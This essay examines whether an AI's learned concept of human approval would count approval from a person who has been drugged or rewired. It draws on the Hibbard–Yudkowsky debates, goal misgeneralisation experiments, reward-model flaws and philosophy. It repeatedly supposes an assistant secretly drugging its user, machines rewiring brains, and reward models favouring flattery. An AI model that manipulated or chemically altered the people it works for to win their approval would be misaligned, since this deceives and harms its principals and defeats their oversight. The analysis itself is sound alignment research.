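# How a learned concept of human approval extends to rewiring or drugging the approver

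## A learned concept of approval and the case it was never shown

Designers of AI systems often want a machine to do what people would approve of, but nobody has managed to write down in full what that is. They usually collect examples instead. People rate a large number of actions, and a learning program fits a rule that reproduces their ratings and can rate new actions. That rule is the *learned concept* of approval. It may differ from the rule its trainers had in mind, and the difference can stay hidden until a case unlike any of the examples arises. Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about one such case, in which a person approves because someone or something has drugged, stimulated or rewired their brain.

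### Learning from ratings

Suppose Ana has an AI assistant at home and has rated 10,000 of its actions yes or no. She pressed yes when it reordered coffee before she ran out, and no when it cancelled dinner with her sister because her calendar looked full. A learning program receives a description of each action, labelled 1 for yes or 0 for no. It scores each description using a formula with many adjustable numbers, compares the score with Ana's label, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the formula scores nearly all 10,000 actions as Ana did. Engineers can then use the formula to choose the assistant's actions directly, or use its scores as a reward for training another system.

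Researchers still use ratings of this kind. On the podcast AXRP (2025), host Daniel Filan and researcher David Lindner discussed a method that gives an AI two rewards at each step, one for how well it did at the task and one as a proxy for how much sense humans think the action makes in the long run.

Ana's 10,000 ratings are consistent with an enormous number of rules. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features describe an action completely (did it cost money, did it involve another person, and so on). There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible actions. A rule is any way of sorting them into approved and not approved, so there are 2^1,048,576 rules. If Ana's 10,000 actions are all different, each rating eliminates half of the remaining rules, leaving 2^1,038,576 that agree with all her ratings. For any action she has not rated, exactly half of these rules would classify it as approved. In *Magical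 Categories* (2008), an essay on why this matters for AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar count for small black-and-white images and concluded that learning from examples is almost entirely a matter of *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in preference for some rules over others, such as simpler ones. The ratings determine the learned concept only in combination with this bias.

Inductive bias usually works well when new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A case from a different source is *out of distribution*, and the statistical guarantees no longer apply to it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he could not trace to any source and that may never have happened. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies all of the 100 other photographs they had held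 back for testing. But when the Pentagon tests it on its own photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks.

The held-back photographs could not expose the mistake, because they came from the same cloudy and sunny days. Ana's held-back ratings have the same limitation. Her engineers might fit the formula to 8,000 ratings and find that it agrees with her on 98 per cent of the other 2,000. That would be good evidence that the formula will agree with her about next week's shopping, but no evidence that it will agree with her about a kind of action that appears nowhere in the 10,000 ratings.

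### Why designers aim at approval

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), described an "approval-directed" agent in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later note on the same design, uses V(a) for the quantity to maximise, which is the extent to which the human operator would consider action *a* a good one "upon reflection". It adds that a formal version would need definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection", which leaves a good deal unspecified.

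Still, rating actions is attractive because the rater has to judge only the next step, while someone who rates outcomes has to judge whole futures. Christiano also expected errors to be mild. If the approver is bored and rates carelessly, she should get a half-hearted assistant rather than a hostile one, and she will notice and correct the problem. He was less comfortable with defining approval purely by labelled examples, which is Ana's situation.

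Relying on a learned concept of approval may be hard to avoid. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), an essay that tries to preserve Christiano's idea without the training methods he proposed for it, points out that an advanced AI might evaluate billions or trillions of plans. No human can review that many, so a learned substitute has to judge them. The essay raises the question of what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the truth, but does not claim to answer it.

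### Smiles, drugs and wires

The worry about altered approval grew out of an argument over happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that future machines should love all humans. He distrusted laws for robots because he imagined a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Instead, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Hibbard saw some of the danger in this, warning that a machine rewarded for average human happiness might learn behaviour that killed the unhappy.

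Critics on a mailing list about superhuman AI described other dangers. Durant Schoon (2003) imagined microscopic "bliss-bots" invading people and adjusting their serotonin. Yudkowsky, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted, objected that either an imaginary drug called "euphoride" or quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy Hibbard's target. Hibbard replied that intelligence means having a model of the world. An intelligent machine's model would connect happiness with family life, shelter, freedom, worthwhile work and friends, and unhappiness with drug addiction, among other things. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and that his model of the world never suggested drugging her.

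This is surely right as a description of Hibbard. But he already had many other values when he heard his wife's voice, and the dispute was about whether a machine trained on faces and voices would acquire them. Schoon had already asked why the elaboration would happen, and why it would happen in the right way.

For some years, discussion focused mostly on imitations of approving humans, such as mannequins. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether a network trained on smiles would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same category as a smiling human, and whether a powerful AI built on such a network would fill the galaxy with these pictures. Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk*. He called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face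 from a human face.

*Magical Categories* was Yudkowsky's fullest response. He wrote that telling two images apart is trivial because their pixels differ, but deciding which category a new thing belongs in is a different problem. Suppose a learner is given some smiles marked plus, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked minus. One rule that fits these labels counts molecular smiley-faces as smiles, and another excludes them. People feel that the second rule is obviously correct because they know what they want the category for. If they were sorting paintings instead, they would say that the Mona Lisa smiles, though she is only paint. Yudkowsky's distinction holds, but it shows only that the labels don't rule out the bad rule, not that a learner would pick it.

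Near its end, the essay moves from fake people to real ones. Suppose Hibbard succeeds, and the machine's concept covers exactly the human facial expressions he would call smiles. A powerful AI could still wire a person's actual face into a permanent smile. The ability to spot fakes wouldn't prevent this, because the face is real. Robin Lee Powell had similarly argued in an email exchange with Hibbard (2006) that the machine could find the brain's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise this as "long-term life satisfaction", which they see in those who are active, loved, and busy with meaningful work and good company, and that the machine would judge as they do. This is his best reply, since it at least concerns an altered person and not a doll, but it assumes that the machine learns from whole lives and extends what it learns as people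 would. Powell thought that an AI could simply lock the "satisfaction centers" on instead.

Later writers moved the argument from smiles to desires. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, thought that an extremely capable machine whose goal is to satisfy human desires could probably score higher by rewiring people to be content lying on the ground than by building a utopia. People's preferences are inconsistent, and satisfying one person often means leaving another less satisfied; rewriting the preferences removes both obstacles. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the lasting name "perverse instantiation" for meeting the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. By then Hibbard had come to treat the problem as real. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "corrupting the reward generator", notes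 Bostrom's term for it, and proposes a design in which humans at one time supply the standard for judging outcomes at another.

### The drug in Ana's tea

Suppose Ana's assistant can now put a drug in her tea that, within an hour, makes her approve of everything it does. When she presses yes, she feels the same approval she felt about the coffee. If someone tells her about the drug, she also approves of having been given it.

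None of her 10,000 ratings covers such an action, because the assistant could not have done it before. Yudkowsky (2006) made this point to Hibbard, arguing that a young AI lacks the power to produce the strange cases, so nobody ever gives it a corrective label for them. An answer in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes a case in which designers label happy, smiling humans as valuable, the AI makes people smile, and for a time the method seems to pass every test.

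The tea raises a further difficulty that the tanks did not, because the action changes the person who supplies the labels. When the network misclassified the Pentagon's photographs, anyone could look at them and label them correctly. Ana will say yes after the tea and would very likely have said no beforehand. Her old ratings do not show whether "approval" meant the pressed button, the feeling behind it, her earlier opinion or her considered one.

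*Magical Categories* has a comparison that fits Ana's case better than the smiley-faces do. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. Yudkowsky argued that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could never teach an AI whether switching off Schiavo's life support was murder. No one in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case played no part in sorting the Greek examples. Similarly, Ana never had to ask whether her approval was her own while she was rating the coffee.

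The *approver* is the person whose approval the AI is trained to recognise or seek. An *altered approver* is one whose judgement has changed because something acted on her brain rather than because anyone gave her reasons. The clearest example is an electrode that switches on a feeling of approval. The drug in the tea is a less clear case, because its effect is more diffuse and wears off. Influences that involve no device or chemical are less clear still, such as keeping Ana short of sleep, flattering her every day for a year, or showing her only news that favours the assistant. Slow persuasion is the least clear case, and if it works by honest argument, she is not an altered approver.

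The cases where the assistant drugs or rewires Ana are the cleanest test of a learned concept of approval. When the assistant persuades her instead, she may have learned something, so her new yes could be a better guide than her old no, and people disagree about where explaining stops and manipulating starts. Persuasion is also not wholly new to the system, since her ratings probably include many occasions when she changed her mind after an explanation. A drug changes her response to the assistant's actions without teaching her anything or making the actions better or worse. If the learned concept still counts that response as approval, it doesn't depend on what caused the approval. The test is not perfectly clean, because Ana presumably rated some actions after a coffee or a glass of wine, but nothing in her data is close to a drug that makes her approve of everything.

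### The verdict, the knowledge and the act

Much of the quarrel between Hibbard and his critics came from running together three questions about a case like the tea:

- Does the learned concept count Ana's drugged yes as approval?
- Does the AI know what Ana and her engineers meant by approval?
- Will the AI put the drug in the tea?

Hibbard mostly argued that the answer to the question about knowledge is yes. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a sceptical essay, does too. It objects that people would consider anyone who proposed forcibly rewiring every brain on the planet for happiness insane, and that it is odd to call the same proposal superintelligent when a machine makes it. The sceptics have a strong case on knowledge, since any current chatbot can explain why Ana would object to the tea.

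But a system can contain an accurate account of what people meant and still classify cases by a different rule. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." If the scoring formula gives 0.97 to the yes Ana gives when drugged, the system uses that score even if another part of it accurately represents her wishes.

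The score a concept gives to drugged approval does not determine whether an assistant will drug the approver's tea. An assistant whose concept counts drugged approval as real approval may still leave her tea alone because a separate rule forbids it to handle drugs, or because it has no way to buy any. Another assistant may drug her for some other reward even though its concept rejects drugged approval. Predicting what an assistant will do requires knowing its motives, its other constraints and its opportunities.

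This section is about whether a concept of approval learned from ordinary ratings counts approval from someone who has been rewired or drugged. It covers what the AI knows and what it would do only where an argument about that question depends on them.

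## Why the ratings leave the verdict open

Ana could mean at least four things by approval, and her ratings of coffee orders and dinner plans fit all four. On the *report reading*, approval is the yes she expresses, such as by pressing the button. On the *brain-state reading*, it is the mental state that normally leads her to say yes, however that state was caused. On the *earlier-self reading*, it is what Ana would have said about the action beforehand if someone had told her what it would do. On the *reflective reading*, it is what she would say after informed reflection carried out by means she accepts.

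When the assistant reordered her coffee, Ana pressed yes and felt approval. She would have agreed to the order beforehand, and would still agree after thinking it over. When it cancelled dinner with her sister, the answer was no on all four readings of approval. The readings differ when something acts on her brain, as the drug in her tea does. Two more cases help to separate them. In one, an electrode moves Ana's finger to the button while she feels no approval. In the other, she is severely depressed and refuses an antidepressant, but someone gives it to her anyway, and after recovering she is glad of it, even on careful reflection.

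| Does her yes count as approval? | Report | Brain-state | Earlier-self | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug in the tea | yes | yes | no | no |
| Electrode that moves her finger | yes | no | no | no |
| Antidepressant refused while ill, welcomed afterwards | yes | yes | no | yes |

Under the reflective reading, approval produced by a chemical can count. Ana's approval after taking the antidepressant counts on the assumption that she accepts recovery from depression as a way of reaching a view. If she does not accept it, her approval does not count.

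### Ten thousand ratings and one more

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little ordinary ratings can settle. Suppose a learner considers only these four readings and prefers short descriptions, so that each extra bit of description halves a reading's starting probability. The report reading takes 10 bits, because a pressed button is easy to describe. The brain-state reading takes 12, the earlier-self reading 15 and the reflective reading 20. The starting probabilities are in the ratio 2^-10 : 2^-12 : 2^-15 : 2^-20, or 1,024 : 256 : 32 : 1. Dividing by the total of 1,313 gives about 78%, 19.5%, 2.4% and 0.08%.

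The learner updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each reading's probability by the probability of the observed label under that reading, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that 1 label in 100 is wrong. Each reading then implies a probability of 0.99 for the label it predicts and 0.01 for the other. All four readings predict the same label for every ordinary action, so the learner multiplies all four probabilities by the same number each time, and rescaling returns them to their starting percentages, even after 10,000 ratings.

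Then Ana's engineers add one case of approval under the drug, labelled "no". The report and brain-state readings predicted yes, so the learner multiplies them by 0.01 and the other two by 0.99.

| Reading | Bits | At the start | After 10,000 ordinary ratings | After one drug case labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 22.5% |
| Brain-state | 12 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 5.6% |
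| Earlier-self | 15 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 69.7% |
| Reflective | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The probability that drugged approval counts falls from 97.5 per cent to about 28 per cent because of a single label.

If anything, the example overstates the support for the readings that reject the drug. Ana's labels are button presses, so the report reading automatically fits all of them, including the times her finger slipped. Real ratings would also contain a few cases on which the readings disagree. For example, she may have pressed yes to a surprise party that she would have vetoed in advance. If only the earlier-self reading gets that rating wrong, its share drops from 2.4 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. So if ordinary ratings favour any reading, it is probably the report reading.

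The argument behind the arithmetic has three premises:

1. Several rules agree with all of Ana's ratings.
2. Those rules disagree about the drug in the tea.
3. A rating can favour one rule over another only if the two rules predict different labels for it.

So something other than the ratings decides how the learned concept applies to the tea. The verdict is *underdetermined*, meaning that two or more rules fit the data but disagree about the case. The first premise is the most open to attack, because of slips and surprise parties, but a handful of such ratings can rule out only some of the rival rules. The third premise holds for neural networks as well as idealized Bayesian learners, because training changes a network in response to its errors, and two rules that give the same answers make the same errors.

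*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally describes a similar ambiguity for systems that act. It defines training as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. Such training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations.

### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives a version in which a thing is grue if it is green until 2020 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined before 2020 supported "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green".

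Simplicity favors green over grue only in some languages. If a language has "grue" (green until 2020, then blue) and "bleen" (blue until 2020, then green) as its basic words, its speakers have to define green as "grue until 2020 and bleen thereafter", which makes green the more complicated concept. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accepts Goodman's point that simplicity depends on the language, but adds that people who choose basic concepts badly suited to the world should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts another response, that evolution tuned human perception to properties worth tracking, so people see green things, but not grue things, as alike.

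The learner's language affects the starting verdict in Ana's case. Suppose the language has a short expression for "what she would have agreed to beforehand" and only a long one for "what she pressed", so that the earlier-self reading takes 10 bits and the report reading 15. With the same ratings as before, the starting verdict on the tea changes from 97.5 per cent yes to 78 per cent no.

Her case is also worse than Goodman's in one respect. Nobody uses the word "grue" outside philosophy, so a learner with a human sense of which concepts are natural would discard it. That sense would not rule out any of the four readings of approval, because all of them are in everyday use. Election officials count marked ballots, whatever the voter felt. A friend who asks whether Ana enjoyed a film is asking about her state of mind. A surgeon relies on what the patient agreed to before the anaesthetic, and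 people who regret a purchase made in a rage appeal to what they think when calm.

An example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein raises a different doubt. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and "quus" is an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has calculated fits both plus and quus, so their past answers don't settle whether what they meant by "plus" makes 68 + 57 equal 125 or 5. Kripke's sceptic claims that no other fact about the person settles it either, including facts about their mind. If the sceptic is right, Ana's engineers could know everything about her brain while she rated the coffee and still not find out which reading she meant.

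Many philosophers think the sceptic goes too far, and the tea seems a poor example for him, since Ana would reject it about as quickly as she would answer 125. The antidepressant is a better example because she may have no settled view until somebody describes the case to her. Her answer would then be new information rather than something already in the ratings.

### Coins, epidemics and random seeds

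None of this shows that real learners choose badly, but some early experiments do. In the best known, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour towards whatever earns reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the coin and simply running to the right would earn the same score. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

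The researchers also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. When they let it walk through the end wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet its "critic", the component that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, and a coin in view made no discernible difference to the estimate. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same points.

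In a maze experiment closer to Ana's situation, the reward in training was a yellow line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training favoured either colour or shape.

When researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for it far more often, and more variation helped further. Even without this variation, the agent collected the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it had not ignored the coin entirely. Researchers later used the game to test ACE, an algorithm for carrying a goal into situations that its training left ambiguous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats an AI's tampering with its own reward as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, the same failure seen in CoinRun.

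D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that chance alone can determine which rule a model learns. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. In one of their examples, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Different pairs of β and D that give the same growth rate fit the early case counts equally well.

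Two invented diseases, one with a transmission rate (β) of 1.2 a day and an infectious period (D) of 1 day, the other with β = 0.25 and D = 20, both initially grow at 0.2 a day. In the standard model, the first peaks with about 1.5 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48 per cent. A program fitted only to data from the first weeks cannot distinguish them, and D'Amour and colleagues found that its forecast depended on the value of D at which its search started.

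They found the same thing in practical systems. They trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the *random seed*, the number that sets the random choices during training. On ordinary test photographs the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its pixelated one. This spread is much smaller than the difference between two concepts of approval, but it is evidence that two assistants trained on the same 10,000 ratings could differ about the tea because their random seeds differed.

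### What tips the choice

Both findings predate today's language models. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute assumes that when several rules fit the data, inductive biases determine which one a model learns. Work from 2025 and 2026 examines what those biases are.

When two rules fit the same examples, the usual guess is that a model will follow the simpler one. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) by giving GPT-4, by then an old model, labelled strings of five to seven binary digits. The labels could be explained by copying the first digit or by taking the majority of three particular digits. When the two rules disagreed on a new string, GPT-4 followed the simpler one. When only the majority rule fitted the examples, it moved towards that rule.

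Their explanation is Bayesian. A rule with more free numbers spreads its probability over more possible data, so it is penalized unless it fits better. For sequences built from three symbols, a rule that looks one symbol back has 6 free numbers and a rule that looks three back has 54. This preference for simpler rules was not built in, since small models trained only on the more complex kind of sequence did not use the simpler rule when it was enough.

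A bias towards simplicity can also lead a model to learn the wrong rule when it could have learned the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare a language model that reads all its earlier working with one that solves each subtask in isolation. The first could learn the correct rule, but they argue that its simplicity bias leads it to a shortcut that relies on irrelevant context. If "she pressed yes" is the shortcut in Ana's data, being able to represent a subtler rule would not ensure that the model learned it.

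Which of two rules is simpler evidently depends on the network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a counting rule and a nesting rule fitted the data equally well. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers but bad nesting. Models with one layer never used the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could use either, depending on their settings and random seed. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, made two-layer models more likely to use nesting and three-layer models more likely to use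 counting.

Some one-layer models classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, and it fails on half of the negative training examples. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training. A learned concept could likewise match Ana's judgments in every ordinary case, while its verdict on the tea depends on a crude cue that is in none of the four readings, such as whether she smiles.

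Earlier training also matters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on one task, with no special instructions in its prompt, made the effects of later fine-tuning spread more widely to other contexts. The order of examples within the first, large-scale training seems to have less consistent effects. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), it helped a few grammatical abilities and harmed a few others. The variety of examples can matter more than their order. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models trained with a small vocabulary relied on which words usually played which role and failed when the researchers reversed the roles, while models trained with a larger vocabulary learned the rule itself.

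Nobody can yet combine these influences into a forecast. Since 2025, researchers have argued about *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly across unrelated topics. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict the outcome from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, but changing the training schedule gave no clearly better result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a superficial feature, the length of the training answers, could largely explain how fast the misbehaviour seemed to disappear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason the misbehaviour spreads so broadly as contested, and according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), matching a training method to a dataset remains largely trial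 and error.

The most direct evidence comes from *reward models*, which learn to score a language model's answers from human ratings and are therefore learned concepts of approval in commercial use. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) recounts that they often give higher scores to longer answers that are no more helpful. Flattery also survives in systems trained on human feedback. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the same explanation as the premises above, that limited preference data cannot separate the true standard from wrong alternatives. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful result in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, proving that a learner can recover the factors that drive people's preferences under certain assumptions about how the data arise. It is hard to see how this would help with the tea, since no rating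 in Ana's data shows her approval both with and without the drug.

### Labelling the drug

If one label can move a learner so far, the obvious remedy is to add labelled descriptions of drugged and rewired approvers to the data. This works on the invented learner up to a point, but labelling the tea "no" also lowers the probability that the antidepressant counts as approved from 97.6 per cent to about 30, because the label mostly raises the probability of the earlier-self reading. More "no" labels for the tea lower it further, since the earlier-self and reflective readings agree about the tea and the odds between them stay at 32 to 1. If the engineers want the reflective reading, they must also label the antidepressant "yes". Two labels of each kind would bring the probability of that reading to about 88 per cent.

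A few cases that separate two goals may not be enough to teach a learner the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in small maze games in which a mouse should find cheese. When the cheese usually lay in one corner, standard training produced mice that sought the corner until the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the levels. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it elsewhere in about 1 per cent of the levels was enough. The paper also proves that an agent can fail every case that separates two goals and still pass training if those cases make up a smaller share of training than the error it tolerates. Similarly, a formula that matches 98 per cent of Ana's 10,000 ratings gets 200 wrong, and all 200 could be drug cases.

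Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better with an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and trains it on those. This protected the mice with far fewer separating levels, and with none if the adversary could create them by editing. But the method depends on the reward being reliable in those levels, which they admit may not hold in unusual cases. Drugging Ana could be such a case because it changes the person who supplies the labels, whereas moving the cheese doesn't change what the cheese is worth.

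The engineers therefore have to ask a sober Ana to rate a description of being drugged rather than the event itself. She reads that the assistant will drug her and that she will then press yes, and she presses no. All four readings agree with that label, because the button she has just pressed, the feeling behind it, her view before any drug and, very likely, her considered opinion are all no. The update to 69.7 per cent assumed that the learner would treat her "no" as a verdict on the yes in the story. If the learner instead treats it as a sign of one more thing that a sober Ana dislikes, the report reading stays at 78.0 per cent, and on that reading a drugged Ana who presses yes in her kitchen still approves. The learner might also rely on the word "drug", which will not appear in the assistant's camera recordings.

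Labels for one kind of alteration also don't settle the next. The rule "Any pressed yes counts, unless she swallowed something first" fits a "no" label for the tea but still counts a yes produced with the electrode. One more label only halves the enormous number of rules that fit Ana's ratings, and under half of the remaining rules, any given unlabelled case still counts as approved. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) makes a parallel point about philosophers who find some fault peculiar to grue, arguing that ruling out that one predicate does not solve the riddle.

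Labels may generalize further when they come with reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compared ways of learning from people's preferences about a simulated robot. Learners without reasons soon stopped improving as the data grew, because more examples of the same kind reinforced their reliance on misleading features. A learner that also received people's stated reasons kept improving. Ana could write "no, because the drug produced my yes and the action didn't earn it". That reason would cover the electrode as well as the tea, but taken literally, it would also reject the approval she gives after recovering from her depression.

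## Which altered approvals people themselves accept

Ana's engineers can't label every way of altering her, but perhaps they don't have to. People have long had to decide whether approval counts when it comes from drunk buyers, sedated patients or relatives with dementia, and they have recorded many of their judgments in law reports and medical journals. If people agree about which altered approvals count, a learner could pick up the answer from these records. Otherwise, more reading will only teach it more about the disagreement.

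### A drunken yes

In *R v Bree* (2007), a rape appeal, the English Court of Appeal held that drunken consent is still consent, unless the person has drunk so much that she can no longer choose. The law is stricter about drugging someone in secret. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, if someone gave her a stupefying drug without her agreement, the court presumes that she did not consent to sex unless the defence points to evidence that she did.

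In contract law, a person who makes an agreement while drunk can confirm it once sober. In *Matthews v Baxter* (1873), a man bought houses at an auction when he was too drunk to know what he was doing. Once sober, he confirmed the purchase, then changed his mind and pleaded drunkenness. The court held him to the sale because he had confirmed it when he could have cancelled it.

For medical treatment, the usual test is what the patient can do. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, describe the test used in England and Wales under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The law presumes that anyone over 16 can decide. If someone challenges this, an assessor asks whether the patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A patient who can't do one of these things lacks capacity for that decision, provided the cause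 is an impairment of her mind or brain. She may still have capacity for a simpler decision.

A person can pass the test while drugged. An opioid can confuse a patient so badly that she loses capacity, but Meier and D'Sa point out that it can also restore capacity to someone in severe pain. Ana would probably fail the test after the tea. She could understand and remember what the assistant had done, but she could hardly weigh it if every consideration led her to approve. English judges have reasoned similarly about severe anorexia, in which a patient may understand the facts about food and still be unable to weigh them. A weaker drug that only made Ana fonder of the assistant would probably leave her capacity intact, and the test would then give no grounds for rejecting her approval.

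### Parfit's addictive drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) removes the practical complications with a thought experiment. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, after which you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, except that the desire becomes painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

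Parfit uses this example to argue against *summative* theories, which measure how well a life goes by adding up the person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracting the unsatisfied ones. Suppose each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Counted daily over a year, the satisfied desires add 3,650 points and the unsatisfied wish subtracts 730, so these theories imply that injecting you makes your life much better. Parfit finds this implausible, and probably few people would be grateful for the injection.

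Parfit shows that a desire-based theory can't simply ignore every desire that you would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has a strong desire not to be in that state, but would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it the state wouldn't be painful. A theory that ignored the desire would imply that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. Parfit prefers *global* theories, which count only preferences about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. On these theories, the drug is against your preferences, because the only ones that matter are that you would prefer not to become addicted and, once addicted, would prefer to stop.

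This answer depends on the addict keeping her opinion of addiction. But the drug in Ana's tea also makes her approve of having taken it. If its effect were permanent, she would have one global preference before the tea and the opposite one after it, and counting only global preferences would give no way to choose between them.

An example from Parfit shows why a person's later approval of being altered can't alone settle whether the change was good for them. Suppose you could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would never regret either choice. If the absence of regret showed that you had chosen the better evening, then each evening would be better than the other. Parfit therefore compares how glad you would be in each case. That may work for evenings, but someone designing a drug to produce approval can make it produce as much gladness as they like.

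### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974, was for decades the standard example of artificial happiness that people refuse. It gives you whatever experiences you want, and while you are connected, you don't know that they are artificial. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year university students given Nozick's scenario preferred reality.

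Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a survey published in 2010. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that their lives so far had taken place inside the machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. A third heard nothing about their real lives, a third heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third heard that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. The percentages that wanted to return to reality, as reported by The Chronicle of Higher Education, appear below with later results from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

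| What people had to decide | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Whether to enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| Whether to enter, in a shorter version (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) | 71% |
| Whether to leave, knowing nothing about their real life (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Whether to leave for life as a rich artist (De Brigard) | 50% |
| What is best for a stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine (Weijers) | about 45% |
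| Whether to leave for a prison (De Brigard) | 13% |

De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still explains the answers by this status quo bias and by aversion to risk. His survey is weak evidence for any precise claim. Only 24 students heard each version, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and he never tested Nozick's original version on the same people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 per cent wanted to leave when he reversed the question, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which people had an obvious reason to stay. About half the students in the other two versions wanted to leave.

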